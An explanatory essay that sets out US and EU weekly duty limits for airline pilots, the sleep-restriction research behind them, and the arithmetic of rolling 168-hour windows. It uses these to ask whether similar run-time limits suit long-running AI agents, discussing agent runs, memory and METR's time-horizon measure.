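# Weekly Duty Limits for Pilots as a Model for Limits on Long-Running AI Agents

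## Flight crew limits and long-running AI agents: the background

Weekly duty limits cap the total hours an airline may assign to a pilot over about seven days. Regulators add them to a separate cap on each shift because sleep between shifts does not always restore a person fully, and some tiredness then carries over to the next day. In the United States, the main limit is 60 hours of flight duty in any 168 consecutive hours (seven days).

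An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text, that works towards a goal by using software tools, one step after another. Companies now leave agents working on a single project for days. People worried about this could adapt the rules for pilots by limiting both how long an agent works without a break and how much it works in a week. If agents make more mistakes the longer they work, that is a good reason for the first limit. The weekly limit adds something only if agents don't fully recover between stretches of work, as when pilots start a shift short of sleep. How much of the aviation model is worth copying therefore depends on what an agent carries over from one stretch to the next, and whether that does any harm.

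### One pilot's working day

The US rules for passenger airlines are in Part 117 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They depend on a few terms that sound interchangeable but have different meanings. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), reprints most of the official definitions.

Suppose a pilot reports to the airport at 07:00, prepares for an hour, flies from 08:00 to 10:45 and flies again from 12:15 to 15:00. After the crew parks the aircraft, the pilot rides home as a passenger on another of the airline's flights and arrives at 17:00.

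Flight time is the time the aircraft spends moving under its own power for flight, which for this pilot is five and a half hours. The flight duty period runs from when the pilot reports until the crew parks the aircraft after the last flight. It lasts eight hours, including the wait between the two flights. Duty also includes any other task the airline requires, such as training, paperwork, loading the aircraft, and the ride home, which airlines call deadheading. This pilot's duty lasts ten hours.

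Whether a task counts toward the flight duty period also depends on when the pilot does it. Under the fuller definition in US regulations (govinfo, 2014), deadheading counts if it comes before a flight, or between flights, with no required rest in between. If the pilot had made the same two-hour trip in the morning, on the way to the first flight, the flight duty period would have been ten hours instead of eight.

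Rest is strictly defined as a continuous period that the airline must fix in advance and during which the pilot is free from all restraint by the airline and has no present responsibility for work. The airline cannot decide afterwards that a quiet afternoon counted as rest. A pilot is also not at rest while the airline may call them in at short notice, even if they are asleep at home.

### The limits in the United States and the European Union

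The first limit a pilot reaches is on the length of a single shift, called a flight duty period. For a crew without extra pilots, *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, sets the maximum by starting time and number of flights. A pilot who starts between midnight and 04:00 may work up to nine hours. A start between 07:00 and noon allows 14 hours with one or two flights, but only 11.5 with seven or more. Flight time within the shift is limited to eight or nine hours. Before each shift, the pilot must have at least ten consecutive hours of rest, with the opportunity for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep.

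Under those rules alone, a pilot could report at 07:00, finish at 21:00, rest for ten hours and report at 07:00 again, day after day. A cumulative limit, which caps the total over a longer span, prevents this. The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* bars airlines from scheduling, and pilots from accepting, any assignment that would take the pilot above 60 flight duty period hours in any 168 consecutive hours. Four 14-hour days make 56 hours, so a full fifth day would be illegal. The 168 hours are a rolling window that moves forward with the clock, so the count does not reset at the start of each week.

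The same section limits pilots to 190 flight duty period hours in any 672 consecutive hours (28 days). Four weeks at the full 60 hours would total 240, so a pilot cannot work the weekly maximum four weeks in a row. Flight time also has cumulative limits. Section 117.25 requires a pilot to have had at least 30 consecutive hours free from all duty in the 168 hours before starting any flight duty period or any period on reserve, when the airline may call the pilot in.

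The European Union's limits look similar. The United Kingdom kept the EU text when it left, and the British regulator's version, the CAA's *ORO.FTL.210 Flight times and duty periods*, caps duty at 60 hours in any 7 consecutive days, 110 in any 14 and 190 in any 28. The airline must spread the 190 hours as evenly as practicable. The CAA's *ORO.FTL.235 Rest periods* also requires a regular long rest "to compensate for cumulative fatigue". This rest must last at least 36 hours, include two local nights (a local night is eight hours between 22:00 and 08:00), and begin no more than 168 hours after the previous one ended. Twice a month the airline must lengthen it to two local days. Airlines may reschedule the rest before it starts, but the EU's aviation safety agency makes clear in EASA's *Re-planning of recurrent extended recovery rest period ORO.FTL.235 (d)* that the 168-hour limit still applies.

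| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in the weekly count | Flight duty period only | All duty |
| About one week | 60 in any 168 consecutive hours | 60 in any 7 consecutive days |
| Two weeks | No separate ceiling | 110 in any 14 consecutive days |
| Four weeks | 190 in any 672 consecutive hours | 190 in any 28 consecutive days |
| Flight time | 100 hours in any 672; 1,000 in any 365 days | 100 hours in any 28 days; 900 in a calendar year; 1,000 in any 12 calendar months |
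| Long rest | 30 consecutive hours free from duty within the past 168 | 36 hours with two local nights, at most 168 hours after the last |

The US and EU limits are both 60 hours, but they count different hours. If the pilot in the example works six such days in a row after a few days off, the US total is 48 hours, because the rides home fall outside the flight duty period. The EU total is 60, which is the limit. A seventh such day would break both sets of rules. The EU total would rise to 70. The US total would be only 56, but the pilot would not have had a 30-hour break within the past 168 hours, because the gaps between shifts last 14 hours and only the final 24 hours of the days off fall inside that window.

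In Europe, a quarter of the time a pilot spends on standby away from the airport counts toward the cumulative duty total under EASA's *CS FTL.1.205 Flight duty period (FDP)* and the standby rules that follow it.

The European rules also limit individual shifts, in addition to total hours. Without rest during the flight, the longest extended flight duty period EASA allows is 14 hours, and only for certain daytime starts with one or two flights. In both Europe and the United States, having hours left in the weekly total does not allow a pilot to work a longer shift, so a pilot who has worked only ten hours all week still may not fly for twenty hours straight.

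### What an agent is, and what a run is

Agents work in a loop. The model receives a goal and some text about the situation, and names an action, such as opening a file or running a test. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then produces the next action from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

A run is one continuous stretch of an agent's work, from start to stop or reset. An agent can be "on" for a month and work for very little of it. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that spend most of their time asleep, meaning that no model is running. A message or a timer starts a run, the agent completes a task, and the run ends with a write to storage. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) gives the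 example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three more weeks for delivery. The job takes over three weeks, but the agent works only in short bursts, so anyone counting its hours would have to choose between the total time and the time spent working.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the actions so far and their results, and it has a fixed maximum size, which a long run will eventually exceed. Software usually handles this by compaction, which means shortening or summarising the earlier part of the run to make it fit. The model then works from the summary. If the summary omits that an approach failed on the first day, the model has no record of the failure unless it was saved in a file.

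Such files belong to the agent's persistent memory, the notes and records it keeps from one run to the next. A reset means stopping an agent and restarting it with some or all of its accumulated state cleared. The operator chooses how much to clear. Many people would still call it a fresh start if the operator wiped the context window and kept every file.

Agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent does part of a larger job, typically with its own context window, and passes its result back. Sub-agents can work at the same time, so one hour of clock time may include dozens of agent-hours.

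Running an agent does not ordinarily change the weights of its underlying model, which are the numbers set by training. Anything that carries over from one run to the next must therefore do so through stored text and files, or through changes the agent has made in the outside world. This is very different from a pilot, whose own body tires.

### How long agents run in late 2026

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes how Claude worked "largely autonomously over 11 days" to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Eleven days is 264 hours, well over a single 168-hour window.

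Dozens of agents did the work, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic reported that Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The 264 hours, or eleven days, are therefore the length of the whole project, and any single run may have been far shorter. The agents' combined hours could also be far higher. For example, two dozen agents working the whole time would total 6,336 hours. The same project might therefore fall well under a per-run limit but far exceed a weekly one, depending on which agents' hours are counted.

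Other accounts from 2026 have the same ambiguity. In February, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) covered coding tasks that could take days or weeks by the clock with only occasional human oversight, such as translating old scientific software into a modern language. In March, Mishra-Sharma's *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026) explained how to organise multi-day work with persistent memory and a team of agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the software company Cursor had used a swarm of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. The browser was buggy and incomplete, and the article noted that running swarms for days or weeks is expensive.

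OpenAI may go further. In August, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relayed a *Wired* report that the company was testing an unreleased mode for its coding agent Codex. In this mode, the agent creates follow-up tasks for itself across sessions and keeps working until somebody puts it "to sleep".

These durations are elapsed times for projects, mostly ones that a company had reason to publicize, and none measures a single agent's unbroken run. They support the modest conclusion that work by agents now commonly lasts longer than the week over which a pilot's duty hours are counted. They don't show how often the agents stopped or what the operators cleared at each stop.

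### Why METR's time horizon does not fill the gap

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes a well-known measure in hours, called a "time horizon", for many models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. A time horizon of 20 hours does not mean that the agent can run for 20 hours, though it is easy to read it that way.

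The hours belong to people. As METR explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each task takes them. They then have an agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In the simplest form, if *h* is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

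*p*(*h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log *h*))),

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to the results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *h* at which *p*(*h*) equals one half, which happens when log *h* = *a*/*b*. The agent's own running time appears nowhere in the formula. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might well finish a 20-hour task within a working day.

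To prevent this confusion, METR (2026) describes the horizon in a note on the measure's limitations as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and says it is not the length of time an AI can work independently. But the misreading persists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites a remark by *MIT Technology Review* that people have often misinterpreted the original plot. Prakash, in a footnote, mentions a common benchmark number for how long an agent can keep working without interruption, which sounds very much like the interpretation METR rejects.

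Two details of METR's method matter more for a weekly limit than the headline figure. METR runs each task six times independently, and nothing is supposed to pass from one run to the next, so the results could not reveal even severe carry-over. METR also treats a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A cumulative limit on agents would apply to a week of many short jobs done one after another, and a time horizon does not measure whether the last job goes worse than the first.

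The scale is rough even as a measure of difficulty. METR's note puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is still indirectly related to run length, because companies have more reason to leave agents running as the agents become able to finish harder work.

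### The legal position on agents' run time

It is unconfirmed whether any law, bill or official framework of 2025 or 2026 limits an AI agent's run time over a rolling period, so a weekly limit on agents is best treated as a proposal until someone identifies such a rule. The aviation rules apply to airlines and human flight crews, not to software. A counterpart for agents would need a quantity to count, a rolling window, a ceiling, and someone responsible for staying below it. In aviation, the airline that schedules a flight and the pilot who accepts it are both responsible, but with agents only a developer or operator could be. Some testers do cap single runs. METR, for example, limits the time and the amount of text in each of its test runs. But testers choose these caps themselves, and the count restarts with every run, so the caps resemble a pilot's shift limit rather than the 60-hour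 weekly limit.

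## Why tiredness builds up over a week

The case for a weekly limit depends on what pilots carry over from one shift to the next and how strong the evidence for that carryover is.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, distinguished three kinds of fatigue when it proposed the current rules in *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2010). Transient fatigue comes from extreme sleep loss or very long hours awake within a day or two, and a proper rest relieves it. Cumulative fatigue comes from mild sleep loss repeated over a series of days. Circadian fatigue is a dip in performance at night, typically between 2 and 6 a.m.

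Sleep debt, a rough measure of cumulative fatigue, is the difference between the sleep a person would have had over the past several days at eight hours a night and the sleep they actually had. The FAA considers people more likely to be fatigued once their sleep debt since their last full night exceeds eight hours. Someone who sleeps six and a half hours a night passes that threshold on the sixth night, even though no single night seems alarmingly short.

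The FAA's final rule, *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), explains that long duty creates sleep debt by leaving less time for sleep. An advisory committee of airlines and unions estimated that a ten-hour rest includes about an hour for travel and another for eating, washing and exercise, which leaves eight hours in bed. But people don't sleep for all of that time. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) reports that people in one laboratory slept for about seven hours when they spent eight in bed. Pilots who sleep during the day are even worse off, because daytime sleep is less restorative.

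### Two experiments from 2003

Two research groups measured the effects of sleeping too little for many nights in a row. Both used the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches a small display for ten minutes and presses a button each time a counter starts running. A response that takes more than about half a second counts as a lapse. People barely improve at the test with practice, so it suits repeated use.

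*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment on 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. The researchers randomly assigned some to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights, and kept others awake for three nights in a row. Lapses of attention stayed rare in the eight-hour group. In the four- and six-hour groups, they kept increasing for the full two weeks, faster in the four-hour group.

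The researchers found that lapses grew almost in a straight line with the total time awake beyond 15.84 hours a day (with a standard error of 0.73 hours). If *w*ᵢ is the number of hours awake on day *i*, the quantity that predicts lapses is

*E* = Σ (*w*ᵢ − 15.84).

A person who is awake for 18 hours a day builds up about 30 excess hours awake over two weeks, or about 58 if they are awake for 20 hours a day.

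The experiment's best-known result is that sleeping six hours or less a night produced deficits equal to "up to 2 nights" without any sleep. This is easy to misread because, as soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out, only the four-hour group reached the two-night level, and only on two of the tasks. The six-hour group reached the level of one night without sleep, which is still a lot for a schedule many people would call normal.

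On a different task, mental addition and subtraction, the four-hour group's scores stayed almost flat while the eight-hour group improved steadily with practice. Van Dongen and Dinges note that without the eight-hour group for comparison, the researchers could have concluded that short sleep had done no damage.

In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues tested 66 volunteers with commercial driving licences. After three nights of eight hours in bed, each volunteer spent three, five, seven or nine hours a night in bed for seven nights. Everyone then returned to eight hours, and the researchers tested them for three more days.

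| Hours in bed | Average sleep (hours) | During the seven days | During the three recovery days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.87 | Lapses rose steadily | Quick improvement after one night, then no more; still slower than at the start |
| 5 | 4.66 | Responses slowed, then seemed to level off; lapses rose | No significant recovery |
| 7 | 6.28 | Responses slowed a little; no significant rise in lapses | No recovery |
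| 9 | 7.93 | No change | No change |

The seven-hour result is much less certain than the others. That group's average speed fell significantly below its starting level only on the second and third recovery days, and it never differed significantly from the nine-hour group's. The researchers also lost some of the vigilance data to technical problems, which left 56 people in that analysis. The three-hour and five-hour results are stronger, but few airline schedules would limit a pilot to three hours in bed a night for a week.

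### Slow recovery, and whether people notice

People seem to recover more slowly from two weeks of short nights than from three nights without sleep. Van Dongen and Dinges describe volunteers who stayed awake for 88 hours and were almost back to normal after two nights with seven hours in bed. After 14 nights of four or six hours, two eight-hour nights undid only part of the damage. Van Dongen and Dinges caution that these are group averages, and that a few especially vulnerable people could have made the whole group look slow to recover.

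Sleep "debt" is only a loose metaphor. The FAA notes that an eight-hour debt does not take eight extra hours of sleep to clear. After one very long stretch awake, people seem to make up much less sleep than they lost, but after many short nights, even a long night may not be enough. In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction* (2010), an experiment with 159 adults, five nights of four hours in bed left deficits that a single ten-hour night did not fully remove.

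The most relevant experiment for a weekly limit would repeat the working week, with several short nights, a couple of long ones, then short nights again. Researchers have rarely studied that pattern, according to the review *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*. In adolescents tested on this pattern, weekend sleep did not bring full recovery, so effects of the first week carried into the second. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* contrasts this finding with young adults, whose sleep returned to its usual pattern within one or two eight-hour nights.

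The young adults' result concerns the structure of their sleep, though, and normal-looking sleep does not guarantee normal performance. Van Dongen and colleagues found that brain activity during sleep changed at once when nights were shortened, then barely changed over the two weeks in which lapses kept increasing, so sleep recordings alone would not have shown most of the build-up. Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied two five-day periods of four-hour nights, separated by one recovery opportunity, and the main measures of sleep also stayed stable from the first period to the second.

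People may also miss their own decline. In Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment, volunteers felt sleepier after the first short nights, but their ratings rose only slightly after that and did not differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. Belenky and colleagues found that only the three-hour group reported growing sleepier, and its ratings returned to normal during recovery while its reactions remained slow. The five-hour group performed measurably worse but reported no significant change in sleepiness.

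Some people do notice when lost sleep impairs them. In *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity*, participants tried harder after losing sleep but still did worse, and they knew it. The researchers suggest that this awareness may fade as the short nights repeat, which would reconcile their result with the older ones. If they are right, people can notice the effects of one bad night but judge them poorly after two weeks of short sleep. That strengthens the case for an outside limit, since the US rules otherwise rely partly on pilots to judge, at the start of each duty period, whether they are fit to finish it.

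### How a model turns sleep into a score

Regulators can't run a two-week laboratory experiment for every possible schedule, so they use biomathematical models, which are formulas that estimate alertness from a person's sleep and the time of day. Most start from two quantities. Pressure for sleep, *H*, builds up while a person is awake and drains away during sleep. The body clock supplies a pressure for wakefulness, *C*, which rises and falls over about 24 hours. Van Dongen and Dinges give the usual approximation:

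alertness ≈ *C* − *H*.

This explains why a sleepless person often feels better at noon than they did at 4 a.m., even though they have been awake longer. Many models also include sleep inertia, the grogginess just after waking.

The standard version has trouble with long runs of short nights, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose each day awake adds an amount *a* to the pressure and each night removes a fraction *r* of the total. The pressure on waking then follows

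*H*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *r*)(*H*ₙ + *a*).

Suppose each day awake adds 12 units of sleep pressure. If a full night removes three quarters of the total, the person wakes with 4 units every morning. If short nights remove only half, the waking level rises from 4 to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5, and it never passes 12. The rise slows because each short night removes more units when the pressure is higher, so the person settles at a new, worse level within days.

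Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses were still rising after two weeks. Belenky and colleagues thought their five-hour and seven-hour groups had levelled off, but the standard models could not explain why those groups then failed to recover. Belenky's team argued that better settings would not fix this, and that the models needed an additional factor for brain changes that take days or weeks to develop and fade. Van Dongen and Dinges considered the question open.

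The disagreement affects how much a weekly limit helps. If performance keeps falling, the last shift of a long week is the most dangerous, and a cap on total hours prevents that shift. If performance levels off after three or four days, a cap does less to make the last shift safer, but it would still help by leaving more time for a slow recovery.

The FAA used a model called SAFTE/FAST, which predicts a pilot's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each minute of a flight duty period. It treated a score of 77, roughly equivalent to a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05, as the minimum. The FAA simulated five consecutive nights of work, each with a sleep break that also allowed a longer shift. The pilot's score stayed above 77 throughout when the breaks lasted at least three hours, but fell below 77 for part of the time when they were shorter.

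The FAA also used the model to relax a rule it had proposed. The proposal allowed at most three consecutive nights unless pilots had a four-hour break each night, which cargo airlines called unworkable. In the new simulations, five nights with a two-hour break each night were safer than three nights with no break, so the FAA allowed five nights with those breaks.

A score of 77 is only as accurate as the sleep data and formula behind it. Airlines usually enter a work schedule, and the model estimates when the crew slept. The criticism by Belenky and colleagues is a reason for extra caution about scores late in a run of short nights. They wrote it nine years before the FAA's final rule, however, and it does not show that the FAA's version of the model was wrong.

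### From lost sleep to a limit on hours

Researchers in a laboratory control sleep, while the law limits hours on duty. Getting from one to the other takes some further assumptions.

A weekly cap is useful when pilots sleep less than their schedules permit, for example because their hotel is noisy, they have to sleep during the day, or their child is sick. The minimum rest already gives pilots a chance to spend eight hours in bed, and people who spent eight hours in bed every night in Van Dongen and colleagues' experiment did fine. If pilots always slept well for those eight hours, at night, the experiments would give little reason to add a weekly cap.

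Counting actual sleep would be more direct. UPS, the cargo airline, raised this idea for sleep breaks during night duty, but the FAA rejected it because airlines would have to track when each pilot fell asleep. The rules instead count the time a pilot has available for sleep. Hours on duty are a similar compromise because they are easy to record but only loosely related to how tired a pilot is.

Weekly totals also don't show what time of day people worked. Five day shifts and five night shifts can add up to the same total, but the nights do more harm. The FAA cites a laboratory study in which people worked five nights in a row and slept by day. Their performance was still impaired after 34 hours off. The agency concluded that the 30-hour weekly rest was not enough for night work, so it limits consecutive nights separately.

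The FAA's argument for a weekly limit is that an ordinary rest period can leave some fatigue behind, but one of its own decisions fits badly with this. It had proposed to cap all duty, including office work and training, at 65 hours in 168. It dropped this cap after airlines objected, reasoning that office work does not significantly affect fatigue in flight if the pilot has a rest period in between. If ten hours off clears the effects of a long day in a training centre, it is hard to see why it wouldn't clear the effects of a long day of flying. Flying may well be more tiring, but training also takes hours away from sleep, which is what causes a sleep debt.

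People also differ widely in how well they cope with lost sleep. Van Dongen and Dinges describe an experiment in which 19 adults twice stayed awake for 36 hours, weeks apart. Those who coped well the first time did so again the second time, and consistent differences between people accounted for 67.5% of the variation in their vigilance scores. Sleeping six hours a night for the week beforehand made little difference by comparison. Any single limit will therefore be too loose for some pilots and needlessly strict for others. The FAA accepts this and says it writes rules for the majority.

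The experiments support having some limit that spans several days, but they don't show whether it should be 55, 60 or 65 hours. The FAA says it based its weekly and 28-day flight duty limits on the standards of other aviation authorities. The Regional Airline Association objected that European limits partly aim to share tiring work fairly among crews, which is not a safety goal. The FAA agreed that the goals may differ somewhat but said it had made its own decisions.

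### Boeing's objection to the 28-day limit

There is less evidence for cumulative fatigue over longer periods. Boeing, Kalitta Air and Omni Air opposed the limit of 190 flight duty hours in 672 hours (28 days), arguing that the weekly limit already dealt with cumulative fatigue. Boeing said there was no scientific evidence that "an event 672 hours ago has a predictable effect on alertness now".

The FAA replied that 190 hours over four weeks averages 47.5 hours a week. Because the weekly limit is 60, an airline can schedule more than 47.5 hours in a busy week if it schedules fewer in a quiet one. The FAA said the two limits together give airlines flexibility and keep the average within acceptable bounds.

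That explains how the two limits fit together, but it does not answer Boeing's objection. The FAA offered no evidence that a month of 60-hour weeks is more dangerous than a month of 47.5-hour weeks. The 2003 experiments can't provide that evidence either, because the longer one restricted sleep for only 14 nights.

Boeing's test is a little unfair, though, because a 28-day limit can make sense even if nobody can detect the effect of one shift four weeks later. If each hard week leaves a pilot slightly short of full recovery, the shortfall could add up over four such weeks. The slow recovery in both experiments makes this plausible, but nobody in this dispute showed that it happens over a month. The FAA's better argument for the limits on flight time, which it kept largely unchanged, was that airlines had operated safely within them for more than four decades.

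### What the European study measured

The EU's aviation safety agency commissioned a study of how well its flight time limits work. *Effectiveness of Flight Time Limitations (FTL 2.0)* (Aeschbach, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) focused on three kinds of demanding duty period and compared crews' reported sleepiness with the predictions of a Boeing model. Crews rated themselves on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more counted as high fatigue.

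For duty periods that began between 06:00 and 13:29, sleepiness at the start of the final descent was higher in duties of 11 hours or more. It was about the same for duties of 11 to 13 hours as for longer ones, and the average stayed below 7. This part of the study covered 148 duty periods.

Crews whose body clocks were in an uncertain state after crossing time zones were more fatigued. The estimated chance of high fatigue exceeded 50% for duties of nine hours or more, but this estimate is based on only 21 such duties. In the largest comparison, which covered 362 duty periods, fatigue kept rising beyond six flights in a day. Crews' fatigue ratings averaged 5.9 at nine flights, below the model's prediction of 6.5.

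These results are useful for single shifts, but none of the three comparisons tested a 7-day, 14-day or 28-day total. The statistical analysis accounted for sleep in the previous 24 hours, but not for sleep or duty over the previous week. The researchers also fed individual sleep records into the model, and its predictions mostly matched the crews' ratings. But the researchers say they were not trying to validate the model, and a good match on one day's fatigue is weak evidence about whether a sixth working day is worse than a second. The crews also rated their own fatigue. In the 2003 experiments, people's sleepiness ratings barely moved while their lapses kept rising, so a study that relies on such ratings could miss the build-up that a weekly limit is meant to prevent.

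## How a rolling 168-hour count works

The case for a weekly limit rests on lost sleep, but the US rule counts only flight duty, so anyone with a record of start and finish times can check it. Let *u*(*s*) equal 1 at any moment *s* when the pilot is in a flight duty period, and 0 at any other moment. With time in hours, the pilot's total for the past week is

*D*(*t*) = ∫ *u*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *t* − 168 to *s* = *t*,

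and *D*(*t*) may not exceed 60. The text in the eCFR bars an assignment if the total "will exceed" 60, so exactly 60 hours is legal. The total must stay within the limit throughout the new assignment, not only at its start.

The total changes at the rate

*D*′(*t*) = *u*(*t*) − *u*(*t* − 168).

During a shift, the first term is 1. If the pilot was off duty at the same time a week ago, the total grows by an hour every hour. If the pilot was on duty then, an old hour leaves the window as each new one enters, and the total stays level. The total can't fall during a shift, so it is always highest at the end. Checking an assignment therefore only requires adding up the flight duty in the 168 hours before its planned finish.

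### Checking one assignment

Suppose a pilot worked from 10:00 to 20:00 last Friday, took the weekend off, and then worked 12 hours a day from Monday to Thursday. The airline now offers a duty from 08:00 to 18:00 this Friday. The 168 hours before the planned finish begin at 18:00 last Friday, so only the last two hours of that shift still count. With 48 hours from Monday to Thursday and ten from the new duty, the total is exactly 60, so the pilot may accept.

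When the pilot arrives at 08:00 this Friday, the total for the past week is 58 hours. It reaches 60 at 10:00 and stays there until 20:00, because last Friday's hours leave the window as new ones are added. A pilot who checked the total only on arrival could wrongly conclude that only two hours of duty were left. The pilot could finish two hours late without breaking the weekly limit, but starting half an hour early would break it, because the pilot was off duty at that time last Friday.

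Plans change during the day, so one check in the morning isn't enough. ALPA's *Guide to Part 117 Flight-Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2019) tells pilots to look back before each flight and count the hours they have actually worked, to the nearest minute. If a delay before takeoff would push the total past 60 hours, the pilot cannot take the flight.

The total depends on what makes *u*(*s*) equal 1. In one of ALPA's examples, a pilot with 50 hours of flight duty in the past five days has been on call for three hours when the airline assigns a ten-hour flight duty period. Only the ten hours count, so the total is 60 if the pilot did no flight duty earlier in the window. If the pilot had spent the three on-call hours on standby at the airport instead, they would have counted too, and the assignment would have been illegal.

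### Why the window moves with the clock

A cap on each calendar week would be simpler, but it would permit much longer stretches of work. A pilot who works 12-hour duties from Wednesday to Sunday, and again from Monday to Friday, works ten days in a row but only 60 hours in each calendar week.

| Day | Hours worked | Total for the calendar week | Total for the past 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 12 | 12 | 12 |
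| Thursday | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Friday | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| Saturday | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Sunday | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Monday | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Tuesday | 12 | 24 | 84 |
| Wednesday | 12 | 36 | 84 |
| Thursday | 12 | 48 | 84 |
| Friday | 12 | 60 | 84 |

Neither calendar week exceeds 60 hours, yet the pilot works 84 hours in the seven days from Wednesday to Tuesday. The separate rule requiring 30 hours of rest each week would stop this pilot on Tuesday, but only after 72 hours of duty in six days. The rolling limit stops the pilot on Sunday night. The next duty can begin on Wednesday, when the first duty starts to leave the 168-hour window.

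The FAA's own reasons for counting consecutive hours were more administrative. Airlines define calendar periods differently, so one airline's day may start at midnight and another's at 9 a.m. A calendar month can also last from 28 to 31 days. Consecutive hours give every airline the same standard, which makes the rule easier to enforce. A group the FAA lists as AMA came closer to the argument about 84-hour weeks when it warned that airlines could abuse calendar periods.

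Boeing and the airline SkyWest wanted calendar periods because they are simpler. The FAA replied that modern scheduling programs and spreadsheets can easily track consecutive hours. It made an exception for the annual limit on flight time, which it left as a limit per 365 calendar days because 8,760 hours would be awkward to use.

The European wording, "7 consecutive days", is more open to interpretation. In the forum thread *60hrs in 7 Consecutive Days* (Humpmedumpme, 2023), a pilot with a European licence described an employer that counts whole calendar days, so that duties crossing midnight can take a pilot over 60 hours in a rolling 168. This is one anonymous account, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose a pilot works six hours before midnight on the first day, 54 hours over the next six days, and six hours after midnight on the eighth. Any seven consecutive calendar days contain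 at most 60 hours of duty, but the pilot has worked 66 hours within a 156-hour period.

### A longer window around the shorter one

The limit of 190 hours in 672 uses the same formula with a longer window. It limits the average to 47.5 hours a week, so quiet weeks have to offset busy ones. An airline could schedule weeks of 60, 35, 60 and 35 hours, or three weeks of 60 hours and one of 10. The European limit of 110 hours in 14 days would rule out the second schedule, because two 60-hour weeks in a row total 120 hours.

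The shorter window is still needed alongside the longer one. Without the 60-hour limit, a pilot working 14-hour shifts every day could use up all 190 hours in about two weeks.

Flight time has a similar pair of limits, 100 hours in 672 hours (28 days) and 1,000 hours in 365 days. The annual limit averages about 83 hours a month. The FAA considered dropping it and lowering the monthly limit to 83, which would have been simpler, but decided that airlines needed room for extra flying in peak months. SWAPA, the union for Southwest Airlines' pilots, argued that if ten months at 100 hours cause no cumulative fatigue, it is hard to see why the eleventh would. The FAA again cited its long experience with the limit, which is a reason to keep a limit that works but doesn't show that a higher one would be dangerous.

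### Two counts the FAA simplified

The FAA proposed and then dropped a third kind of cumulative limit, the 65-hour cap on all duty. It also proposed a cap of 200 hours in any 672, and would have set both caps slightly higher for pilots on call at short notice or travelling as passengers in seats that fold nearly flat.

Suppose a pilot spends ten hours a day in the airline's office from Monday to Thursday, then works 14-hour flight duties on Friday and Saturday. The total of 68 hours would have exceeded the proposed cap, but only 28 of those hours count as flight duty if the pilot had a proper rest each night.

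The Regional Airline Association called duty a nebulous concept and said that so many overlapping limits would be hard to track. Other airlines argued that extra office work creates no risk of an accident unless a flight follows. The Independent Pilots Association, a union, replied that a day at a desk makes managers more prone to fatigue if they fly that night. The FAA sided with the airlines and told the union that office work already counts as flight duty if the pilot flies afterwards without a rest period in between.

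The final rule therefore leaves out a lot of work. ALPA gives the example of a pilot who flies on the first day, attends ground school for three days and trains in a simulator for three more. All seven days are duty, but the airline needn't schedule a 30-hour rest until the pilot is about to fly or go on call again.

The FAA also changed how it counts extensions. When something unexpected happens before takeoff, the captain and the airline may extend a shift up to two hours beyond the normal maximum. The FAA had proposed allowing only one extension of more than 30 minutes in any 168 hours. Several airlines wanted two or three a week, and two scientists, Belenky and Graeber, said there was no evidence for a limit of one in seven days. They suggested at most two, and never on consecutive days.

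The FAA kept the limit of one extension but changed when the count restarts. Under its proposal, a pilot who worked an extended shift on Day 1 and then had two days off could not have accepted another extension on Day 4. The agency called this illogical, since the pilot would have had 48 hours of rest. In the final rule, the count restarts after a rest of at least 30 hours. The FAA added that pilots and airlines would therefore not have to track a rolling 168-hour period every day.

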